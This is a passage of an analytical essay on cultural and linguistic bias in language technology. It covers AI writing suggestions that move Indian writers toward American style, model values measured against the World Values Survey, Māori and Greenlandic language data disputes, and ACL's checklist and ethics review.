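The suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw and Americans 19%, so each accepted suggestion sped up Indian writers less. But people who accept more suggestions will probably accept some less useful ones, and the total time is what matters to a writer.

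The paper also reports that Indians edited suggestions in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%. The statistical test treated 100 resamples of the same texts as independent data, and with only 260 texts, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence of allocational harm.

### How far Indian writing moved

To compare style, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

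cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, so the suggestions drew both groups towards a common way of writing.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared texts when only one group had AI suggestions, because cosine similarity alone can't show which group moved towards the other. Indian texts written with AI were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, while American texts written with AI were 0.12 standard deviations closer to unaided Indian writing. The Indian shift was about twice as large, but both shifts are small. They are also less certain than the paper's tests imply, because the tests treated thousands of pairs of texts from only 118 people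 as independent.

A simple program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6% of the texts written alone and 83.5% of those written with AI. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than guessing "Indian" every time. The paper takes this as a sign of deep changes in style, since a request for leave mentions no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country. But common suggestions for the email included "finds you well", a stock phrase in office English everywhere, so part of the convergence may be towards stock phrases rather than American style.

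Better grammar does not seem to explain the change, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount for Indians and Americans. Vocabulary does appear to have shifted. Without AI, Indians repeated words more than Americans did, and with AI this difference disappeared.

The first food the program suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions. Among Indians, 12.5% chose Christmas without AI and 13.9% with it, and the share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, a change too small to mean much in groups of this size. People's descriptions of their choices seem to have changed more. One Indian writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one writing with AI described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". If this is typical, it is a mild representational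 harm, because the second description, though not false, could fit almost any festival.

### Where the American default comes from

The shift comes partly from the training text. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how often 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words ending in "-ize" or "-ise", appeared in six large text collections. When a word had two spellings, the American one made up between 73% and 87% of uses. British conventions have long been standard in Indian schools and government. Spelling is only a small part of culture, but it gives a rough idea of where a text comes from.

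Nayeem and Rafiei also checked 21 public datasets for later stages of training, including training on people's ratings of answers, and found that American forms were more common in all of them. American forms made up 81% in the data on preferences and safety. In each of five model families, the preference for American forms was stronger after the later training, although the comparison can't prove that the ratings caused the increase.

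The raters are often American. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of ratings, 57.3% of the annotators for general tasks were in the United States and 2.8% were in India, though India's share was 19.9% for coding tasks. Raters' opinions can pass into the reward model, a program that learns from their ratings to score new answers. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested one such model on questions whose answer is a country, and found that its scores largely matched Americans' opinions of those countries in Gallup polls. These datasets and models are public, and the data used to train GPT-4o may differ.

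The last cause is the interface, since pressing Tab is easier than thinking of another phrase. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 149 new participants, and Indians again relied on AI more, with AI supplying 44% of their text and 18% of Americans' text. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions about values. AI supplied 24% of the text for those who saw the chart just before writing, without comparing it with their own values, and 36% for those who saw no chart. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so it probably worked as a general warning. The difference suggests that people who saw no chart accepted many suggestions out of convenience.

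A writing assistant's default style can also push Americans away from their own. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to a boss in their own language, first alone and then with two kinds of AI draft, one direct and one full of apologies and polite hedges. Per 100 words, the Japanese used 3.7 fewer hedges and apologies with the direct draft than when writing alone, and the Americans used 4.9 more with the apologetic draft. A draft in the style of the writer's own culture changed the count by only about 0.2 for the Japanese and 0.5 for the Americans.

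Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture. A simpler explanation is that people hardly edited the drafts. Between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so style was bound to change most for people whose own writing was least like it. The researchers also chose the most contrasting drafts they could generate. The clash would often be milder in normal use, because the same models wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese.

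### Comparing models with the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in many countries about religion, family, trust and politics. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used it and a related European survey to compare five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories.

They took ten questions, for example whether more respect for authority would be a good thing. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the two weighted combinations of the ten answers that best capture the differences between countries. After rescaling, these become coordinates on a map:

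x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01

A high x means that people value self-expression and tolerance more than economic and physical security, and a high y means that they are more secular than traditional. The researchers told each model that it was an "average human being", asked it the same questions and placed its answers on the map. The measure of cultural difference is the straight-line distance between two points:

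d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. The ten that answered enough questions were all in the self-expression half of the map. GPT-4o was at (3.66, 0.18), only 0.45 from the OpenAI models' average position of (3.35, 0.50) in the earlier study.

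Models show a similar lean when they give advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three leading models about ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of people from ten countries. On a scale from 1 (put the group first) to 5 (put the individual first), the advice averaged 0.76 points higher than local survey answers, and 1.85 points higher for Nigeria. The advice about challenging a manager, however, was slightly more deferential than the surveys would predict. The exact figures deserve little weight, because other models scored the advice, and those scores were compared with people's answers to survey questions on related topics.

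### Why the results shift with wording and language

A language model works by prediction, so small changes in a question can change its answer. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the same questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan. Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in any tone, so it does not appear on the map.

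To judge how reliable each answer is, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The ratio's numerator is the variation between repeated runs plus the variation between wordings, and its denominator is the variation between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. This is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Western than another. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they all lean the same way, because if every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the variation between models would be small and the ratio high.

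Asking a model questions in another language does not reliably bring its answers closer to those of the people who speak that language. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4, in seven languages, and measured the gap between the models' answers and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with asking in English, the effect of asking in the local language ranged from narrowing the gap by 0.012 to widening it by 0.034. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how someone from the country would answer reduced its gap from 0.343 to 0.270, so the model can predict other countries' values more accurately than its ordinary answers reflect them.

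A gap of zero is usually impossible on this measure. If 60% of people in a country answer yes and 40% answer no, a model that answers yes still has a gap of 0.4. Individual languages also don't have a consistent bias. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the difference between two languages can shrink or reverse from one topic to the next.

Some researchers also reword the questions. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) replaced "Do you feel" with "Does the average person feel" to get models to answer. The new wording calls for a prediction, and results from Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that a model's predictions can differ from the answers it gives as its own.

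### Choice, countries and stereotypes

Indian writers may want to sound American, especially if they work for American clients, and an assistant that helps them do so is useful. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask their participants what style they wanted, but accepting a suggestion is poor evidence of wanting it. The Americans in the Japanese-American experiment kept nearly all of the apologetic draft, and it is unlikely that so many of them already wanted to apologise more to their boss.

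Countries are also poor stand-ins for cultures. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European. The models agreed more with richer and better-educated people. Country explained about as much of the variation in agreement as 15 personal characteristics combined, including income, education and religion. Country and these characteristics together explained considerably more. An Indian engineer who works in English may therefore be closer to the model's default than a farmer in the same state. The paper also cites research questioning whether the World Values Survey measures the same values outside rich democracies.

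It is also debatable whether a model should match the average opinion in a country. A gay man in a country where most people condemn homosexuality would not get better advice from a model that agreed with them.

Telling a model which culture to imitate helps in some cases but makes the match worse in others. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone from a given country, its average distance from the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. In Jeripity Venkata's study, Japan was the only country for which the models gave more group-minded advice than expected from the survey, which looks like an old stereotype of the Japanese. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) found that regional models also lacked cultural alignment, so building a model for one region doesn't guarantee a better match.

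### What a research requirement could reach

A conference could require papers that publish ratings to state where the raters live, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* does. It could also ask papers on models' values to report results for several prompt wordings, which would take only some extra computing.

In some cases, researchers could afford to meet a requirement to test writing assistants on people from more than one country. Agarwal and colleagues paid $2 per person, or $236 in all. But they could find only a limited number of Indians on their recruitment site, and recruiting Hausa speakers would probably be harder. Both experiments with Indian writers took place entirely in English, so a rule that only counted languages would miss the shift towards American style, just as it misses prejudice against AAE.

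The default style is a product design choice. Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge leave autocomplete on unless the user turns it off, and users usually cannot choose the model's style. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that companies ask users for samples of their own writing. Sakai and colleagues suggest adjusting politeness to the user's culture, but warn that doing so automatically could stereotype people. Researchers can test both ideas, and funders could pay for that work, but research requirements cannot make companies adopt either one.

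## Research meant to help small languages

A new dataset or model for a neglected language reduces inequality only if the language's speakers get something they want and can use. Researchers usually publish before anyone knows whether that will happen.

### The promises in 100 papers

In *Beyond Good Intentions*, Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026) studied how researchers justify this kind of work. They chose 100 papers on multilingual NLP and low-resource languages, starting with well-known and highly cited ones. They then followed citations, added papers from prominent research consortia, and searched the ACL Anthology for terms such as "low-resource", "revival" and "decolonization".

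Two of the three researchers labeled each paper's goals, methods and evidence, working mainly from its introduction. A paper could have several labels, and the two agreed more than 90% of the time.

| Label | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Goal: serving a specific community | 55 |
| Goal: reducing inequality more broadly | 48 |
| Argument: a concrete contribution leads to a defined outcome | 85 |
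| Argument: technology will solve a social or political problem | 14 |
| Argument: the work will save a language or help to decolonise | 11 |
| Support: earlier NLP papers | 76 |
| Support: opinion | 28 |
| Support: a sense of threat | 11 |
| Support: research from other fields, or polls | 9 |

By their count, 42% of the papers relied on weak evidence. Some authors cited a threat or an anecdote, some cited little beyond their own work, and others claimed broad benefits that had little to do with their technical contribution. For example, authors may cite earlier NLP research to show that a language is endangered, then present a dataset without explaining how it would lead more people to speak the language.

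Most authors state how their work should help, and 85 papers link a concrete contribution to a defined outcome. Far fewer give evidence that the work will help. Only nine papers cite a poll or research from another field, although NLP papers are an unlikely source of evidence about what keeps a language alive.

Ousidhoum and colleagues also matched ten of these papers with ten on the same tasks in English or Chinese. The English and Chinese papers mostly promised better performance or more reliable tests. The papers on other languages more often promised disaster relief, literacy or less ethnic tension, even when their main contribution was a benchmark. Ten pairs are too few to show how common this is, and some authors may exaggerate because reviewers expect more from papers on languages other than English.

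The sample probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because a search for "decolonization" will turn up unusually ambitious papers. The researchers also may have missed qualifications later in the papers, and they did not ask any authors for their views. More importantly, they examined the papers' claims rather than their results, and a dataset can be useful even if its authors justified it badly.

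Large technology companies clearly owned about 20% of the datasets, models and other artefacts. A company can let anyone use a dataset it owns for free, so ownership alone does not determine who benefits, but the company can change the terms later.

Large collaborations may also give local researchers less than they hope. The number of ACL papers with more than 15 authors rose from 9 in 2019 to 135 in 2025, and Ousidhoum and colleagues report that first-time authors almost never publish again. However, about half of the papers with this many authors since 2015 appeared in 2024 or 2025, so many of those first-time authors have hardly had time to publish again.

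Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest that authors ask whether they would make the same claim about a well-resourced language and, if not, what justifies the difference. Nobody would claim that a new program for finding names in English news stories promotes equality. Asking the question takes little effort, and the difference may be justified. For example, the first speech recogniser for a small language may let people search decades of recordings, while another one for English changes little.

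### What speakers want

Steven Bird, who has worked with Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, objects to how researchers define the problem. In *Decolonising speech and language technology* (2020), he argues that Indigenous people often react badly to the idea that their languages are data for outsiders to collect. In *Local languages, third spaces, and other high-resource scenarios* (2022), he rejects the idea of ranking languages from poor to rich in data and trying to move the poor ones up. Many people who speak a small language also speak a larger one, which they use for writing, trade and the web. They may value the small language for reasons unrelated to software.

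On this view, a language without a chatbot may not be missing anything. Researchers who assume it lacks data will collect data, but if they consulted the speakers first, they might learn that the speakers want something else or would prefer to be left alone.

Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, put the question to speakers directly. In late 2024 they collected 811 valid responses from speakers of 70 of Indonesia's more than 700 regional languages. Respondents rated the importance of six technologies for their own language, and the researchers turned the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

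score = (3a + 2b + c) / 3n

Here a is the number of people who answered "very important", b the number who answered "important", c the number who answered "not very important", and n the total. If 60 people out of 100 choose the first answer, 30 the second and 10 the third, the score is 250/300, or 0.83.

Search came first with 0.860, followed by machine translation with 0.771. Grammar checkers, speech synthesis and speech recognition scored between 0.67 and 0.70. Digital assistants, the closest of the six to a chatbot, came last with 0.664. Translation's second place is uncertain because the researchers asked about it differently. They listed five uses of translation and counted anyone who chose at least three as answering "very important".

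People most often wanted translation from their regional language into Indonesian, followed by the reverse. A researcher who builds an English-Javanese translator is therefore working on a lesser need. Priorities also differ between places. Al Kautsar and colleagues cite a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, who cared more about digital assistants that understand dialect than about translation or spell-checking.

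Speakers of threatened languages rated all six technologies 4 to 9% higher than the full sample did. The 17 speakers of moribund languages, which are close to extinction, rated translation 21% lower and grammar checkers 35% lower. This group is very small, but an official responsible for reviving languages told the researchers about a similar case. The last people who know any Beilel are five pairs of siblings who barely understand it. They mainly use other languages, such as Kabola, and had declined the government's help.

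So Bird is right that researchers cannot assume that speakers want the technology, but most of these respondents did. They were probably keener than the average speaker, because the researchers recruited them online through teachers, journalists, universities and language groups, and about five in six had a university education.

People who want a language tool may still object to how it is built. In the survey, 11% of respondents opposed using public text or recordings to develop technology for regional languages. Respondents' awareness of privacy problems and general feelings about AI explained little of this opposition.

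### How Te Hiku Media built a Māori speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in Kaitāia, in far northern New Zealand, and is accountable to the area's five tribes. It has archived its broadcasts since 1990, including many recordings of native speakers, and wanted software to transcribe them. According to *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), the station built its own models because large technology companies did not expect to profit from the Māori language.

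A speech recogniser learns from recordings with matching text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how the station first explained the project to elders, because it wanted their support and pronunciation, and they came in to read phrases aloud. The station also needed far more speech, including from children and people who had learned Māori as a second language, so it launched a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of labeled speech.

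The station has continued to improve the recogniser. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours while the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for bilingual speech.

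The station does not rely on the error rate alone. People in its region often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier versions of the recogniser transcribed such words in the standard spelling. A new version had a lower error rate overall but sometimes split them, so that "whakamua" (forward) became "haka mua", which is gibberish. The station's language specialists noticed, and the team held the version back. The new version also confused "ko" and "kua", two words that can mark tense, but the specialists would have accepted that because the sentences were still grammatical.

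The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had taught the recogniser to connect the sound "h" too strongly with the letter. They added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional pronunciations and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between languages. This solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. A company that judged the version before this fix by its average score would probably have released it, making the product worse for the people who had supplied much of the speech. Average scores hid errors on AAE in the same way.

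Few communities could afford to copy this. Mahelona lists $15 million in funding and says a treaty claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G paid for the speech research. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that New Zealand's business ministry also funds Papa Reo, a seven-year project in which Te Hiku is building a platform for smaller Indigenous communities to make their own tools. The project could lower the cost for those communities, though they would still have to gather the speech and find people to check it.

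### The dispute over Māori recordings

Te Hiku collected the speech under its own Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence allows the station to use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori people. It also covers partnerships with outside organisations, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. An ordinary open licence would let any company train a product on the recordings and sell it. Under Te Hiku Media's terms, people who upload recordings to the station's transcription service remain the guardians of those recordings and decide whether the station may use them to improve its software.

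OpenAI released its speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than four times the amount of Māori speech that Te Hiku's campaign had collected.

Members of the station's team responded with a post titled *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023) quotes their main questions: where OpenAI got the Māori data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build a model from the data and release it. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one user proposed retraining Whisper without Māori.

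The case for Whisper is that it is free and gives Māori speakers another tool, which they might not have had if OpenAI had needed every speaker's permission. A restrictive licence can also keep good recordings out of products that many Māori people use. The experts Chandran cites accept that technology like Whisper can help preserve a language, but they fear that taking speech without consent will distort Indigenous culture and deprive people of their rights.

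The station's questions remain open however well Whisper transcribes Māori. Once a company has the recordings, the people who made them cannot bargain over accuracy, price or permitted uses. The licence lets them bargain over recordings the station holds, but it cannot stop a company from copying audio already on the open web. Mahelona therefore advises other communities to start a radio station but not to store their recordings on free platforms such as YouTube or Facebook.

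Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* reports that a researcher named Keegan decided not to publicly release a model that produces a synthetic Māori voice, and is discussing guardianship of it with three tribes. *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026) reports that developers in northern Canada also want their software for the Inuit language Inuktitut to remain community-owned, partly to guard against malicious uses of AI.

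Research requirements could make this kind of work harder. Some researchers want every paper's data and models to be public so that others can check the results. A conference that required this without exceptions would exclude communities that share their speech only under certain conditions.

### Machine translation and the Greenlandic Wikipedia

In *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a member of Wikimedia's language committee explains the September 2025 decision to close the Greenlandic edition. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and many were machine-translated, at first by experimental Greenlandic systems and later by tools such as Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to keep finding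 and deleting nonsense.

Such articles can do more harm than a bad page in English because developers have long used Wikipedia as training text. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a language has a million words of genuine text online and someone posts a million more of faulty translation. If a developer collects all of it, half the training text for the next translation system is wrong. People may then use that system to write more articles. English has so much more text online that a million faulty words would make no noticeable difference.

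A fairly small amount of genuine text can keep this kind of training stable, but a developer who cannot read Greenlandic will struggle to tell whether the data contain any. The committee member gives the risk to the language as one reason for closing the edition, along with the lack of users and an apparently negative attitude in Greenland towards the project. The account doesn't show that the articles damaged any later model.

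Machine translation allowed people to fill the Greenlandic site without writers, though it did not cause the shortage of them. Te Hiku also used software, including to produce artificial speech for training, but it had specialists who could recognise a bad result and the authority to stop its release. The Greenlandic edition had one person cleaning up what the public added. The usual counts of resources show gains for both languages despite this difference.

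A research requirement based on the number of languages in papers or datasets would work poorly, because researchers could meet it by automatically translating an English dataset. Requiring a competent speaker to check a sample of the data would be more useful, although it would cost more for languages with few readers.

### The commitment of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Gates Foundation and 59 other organisations announced a plan to improve AI in neglected languages. The foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the African research network Masakhane, UNICEF and Senegal's telecommunications ministry, but not Te Hiku Media.

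The text of the commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, sets a shared goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in current models to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. The signatories plan to build shared language data, measure progress, turn the data into working tools, and protect privacy and consent as they bring the tools to people.

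The commitment adds money, data and software where they are lacking, without restricting anyone's research, including research only on English. It also reaches companies that a conference has no power over. Google, for example, already funds the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). That is 30 times as much speech as Te Hiku had for training.

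The text does not require any signatory to spend a particular sum or support a particular language. It sets no penalty for failure, so for now a signatory that does nothing risks only embarrassment. ABC News reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised and that the foundation may "nudge" partners to fill larger gaps. The coalition will work out its structure and governance over the coming year. The week before, the foundation had made a separate pledge of $1 billion for AI in health, education and farming, not for languages.

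The goal also does not define what it means to be able to use AI in a language. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly told the Associated Press that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular", although its best model does nearly as well on exam questions in Yoruba and Swahili as in English. If the coalition measures progress with exam questions, it could declare success for some languages almost immediately. A test of spoken conversations about a sick child would set a much higher standard.

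Counting people favours large languages, just as weighting test scores by speakers does. All Greenlandic speakers make up about 0.002% of 3.4 billion people, so the coalition could meet its goal without helping any language of that size, and small languages would need another source of support.

The plan to share data under open licences may also conflict with the promise to respect data sovereignty, a community's control over its own data. The commitment does not specify what happens if a community wants to share its speech only on certain conditions, as Te Hiku does. One signatory, Mozilla Data Collective, already runs a platform where communities can offer data on their own terms. If the coalition accepts such terms, some of its shared data will not be open to every developer.

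## The checklist and ethics review at NLP conferences

The ACL's rules have more force than the September 2026 commitment because NLP researchers who ignore them can lose their chance to publish. Researchers who submit papers to ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review service that ACL conferences share, must complete its Responsible NLP Research checklist. Reviewers can also refer a paper for a separate ethics review.

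### What authors must answer

ACL Rolling Review made the checklist compulsory in December 2021 and based it partly on the checklist of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Its 18 questions cover limitations and risks, data and software, experiments, human annotators, and AI assistants. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". They must identify the section of the paper that contains the information if they answer "yes" and give a reason if they answer "no", but they don't have to explain "not applicable".

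Questions A2, B5 and D5 relate most directly to inequality. The table applies them to a hypothetical hate-speech detector trained on English tweets.

| Question | What it asks | What a full answer might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | Does the paper discuss potential risks? | The detector may flag harmless posts in AAE. |
| B5 | Does the paper document its data, including languages and demographic groups? | The tweets are in American English and include little AAE. |
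| D5 | Does the paper report where the annotators come from and their basic demographics? | Few of the people who labeled the tweets speak AAE. |

The guidance for A2 asks whether the research excludes certain groups or leads to "under or overexposure of specific languages", and refers authors to Hovy and Spruit. It doesn't say how much underexposure is too much. Almost any English-only paper adds a little to the neglect of other languages, but few do so noticeably on their own. The guidance also says that many papers are likely to be foundational research with no particular application, so an author can reasonably conclude that the question does not apply.

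The guidance for D5 is confusing because the question is about annotators, but the guidance is to describe the people who wrote the text and the population they represent. Annotators and writers both matter for the detector, because AAE speakers may be missing from either group.

All three questions ask only whether the paper contains certain information. A team that writes "we tested only standard English, and the detector is probably worse for AAE" has complied fully. A team may also answer "no" and explain why, and ACL Rolling Review says this is not grounds for rejection. It does reject papers without review if authors systematically give neither a section nor a reason, and it can do the same for misleading answers. The checklist therefore requires disclosure but does not penalise work for benefiting people unequally.

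Since December 2023, authors have also had to include a limitations section. Under the guidance, they should consider how many languages they tested and, if they study bias, state which definition they use, as Blodgett and colleagues had urged. A separate ethics section remains optional.

Authors can complete the checklist form from the time they submit until 48 hours after the deadline. The service urges them to read the questions much earlier, but *ACL Ready* (Galarnyk, Routu et al., 2024) reports that authors often fill in the checklist at the last moment. By then, a team that never asked its annotators where they live will struggle to find out.

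Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has capped submissions at the number its reviewers can handle. It guarantees a paper a review only if its authors bring a qualified researcher who agrees to serve the reviewing system and vouches that the paper is ready. Each researcher can do this for at most two papers. The rule addresses workload, not inequality, but it may affect who can publish more than the checklist does, because a group in a country with few established NLP researchers may find it harder to satisfy.

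### Bender's rule and data statements

Under the guidance for B5, authors should name the language of their data, even when they use a well-known benchmark. This advice goes back to the linguist Emily Bender, who in 2011 told authors to state which language they studied "even if it's English". In 2019 several researchers independently named the practice after her, as she recounts in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*.

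Her reason is that a method tested only on English may depend on features of English, such as its few word forms, the spaces between its written words, and its fairly fixed word order. In one study of text messages, information about parts of words did not help a program classify English messages but helped greatly with messages in Chichewa, a language of southern Africa whose words take many forms. An author who tested only English could have concluded that such information was useless in general.

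Naming the language studied warns readers not to assume that a result in English holds for other languages, and it lets people count how much research each language receives, but it does not produce software for Chichewa.

Many authors have not followed even this simple rule. Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, read 420 papers from ACL conferences between 1979 and 2020. Of these papers, 55% named the language studied and another 13% had no need to, for example because the work was theoretical. The other 32% should have named it but did not, which is 37% of the papers to which the rule applied. At LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, only 8% of papers broke the rule.

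These figures can't be used to judge the checklist, which came later. They are also weak evidence of Bender's influence, because the sample contains ten papers from each year and most are from before 2011. Ducel and colleagues also ran a program on nearly 7,300 ACL papers and found little change over time, apart from a possible improvement in 2020. *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction* (Gagnier and Kirubakaran, 2026) reports that the language studied is still often unclear. Its two annotators chose exactly the same languages for 73% of 431 papers. Some of the disagreement was probably over papers that mention several languages, so it does not show that those papers left out the language studied.

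Bender considers naming the language the bare minimum. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes a fuller description, called a data statement, for every dataset. It covers why the creators chose the texts, which variety of the language they contain, and when, where and for whom they were produced. It also describes the speakers and annotators, including their age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. A paper that introduces a dataset would include the long version, and later papers that use the data would include a summary of 60 to 100 words.

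Naming English as the language of the imaginary detector's data would satisfy Bender's rule. A data statement might add that the creators found the tweets by searching for insults, and that the annotators were mostly white Americans who did not speak African American English (AAE). Before training anything, a reader could then suspect the bias that Sap and colleagues found.

A full data statement is not always possible. Nobody knows who wrote most web text, and details such as age, gender and occupation can identify annotators when the group is small, as in a language with few readers. Bender and Friedman accept ranges instead of exact values and suggest asking people for permission. Their two examples show that researchers can write data statements, even for existing datasets, but the pair did not test whether the statements change how anyone uses the data. The checklist recommends data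 statements but does not require them.

### Who flags a paper and who decides

Reviewers and the editors who handle papers can attach an ethics flag to a paper that may need a separate ethics review, and they must give a reason. Ethics chairs check the flags and send the serious cases to an ethics reviewer, who compares the paper with the ACL's code of ethics and suggests how the authors could fix each problem. The chairs pass the recommendations to the conference organizers, who decide whether to accept the paper, reject it or accept it on condition that the authors make changes.

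ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* reports that about 4% of submissions have received a full ethics review and recommends 5%. But for 10,000 submissions, it suggests recruiting 80 to 120 ethics reviewers with an average of 2.5 papers each, which would cover only 200 to 300 papers, or 2 to 3%. Elsewhere, the ACL says it lacks the people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like.

Mistaken flags take up some of the time available for ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, report that a "huge majority" of flagged papers were flagged without a stated reason. Many other flags concerned a missing ethics section or a badly completed checklist, neither of which justifies a full review. A poor answer to A2 therefore leads to an ethics review only if someone identifies a specific problem with the research.

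ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* shows how rarely the process ends in rejection.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

Nine conferences since 2020 have reported how many papers they rejected on ethical grounds. Together they flagged 1,682 papers and rejected at most 26. Conditional acceptance was more common, so the process gets some authors to change their papers. At ACL 2025, reviewers found no real issue in 24 of the 154 papers they examined and only minor ones in 68.

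The counts leave out authors who improved or abandoned a project because they expected a review. They may also miss rejections by ordinary reviewers and editors, who can turn down a paper on ethical grounds themselves. An editor did this at ACL 2021, and the ethics chairs let the decision stand.

### Whether unequal benefit can count

Under the rules, reviewers can object on ethical grounds to a system that treats groups unequally. The ACL's code tells researchers to "be fair and take action not to discriminate". ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* list failure to address biased data or biased output as a possible violation. A reviewer could apply this to a detector that wrongly flags AAE five times as often as other English, and ask the authors to report error rates by dialect. But the objection must be specific. The guidelines criticise a sample review that predicts biased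 medical diagnoses without naming the relevant part of the code or suggesting a remedy.

It is much harder to object to a paper because it studies only English. The guidelines define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of NLP research, and studying English is the norm. In the surveys Bender collected, English featured in between 55% and 90% of the work at ACL conferences from 2004 to 2016. Reviewers who apply a standard based on the field's norms can catch an unusually harmful paper, but not a harm that builds up from thousands of ordinary ones. The guidelines add that norms evolve, so English-only research could one day count as an issue, but only after most researchers had moved away from it.

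The ACL also advises ethics chairs to consider only ethical issues in how authors carried out their research, which would include scraping private data or failing to protect people's identities. Under that advice, an English benchmark raises no concern if its creators paid the annotators fairly and obtained their consent, regardless of how it affects research on other languages.

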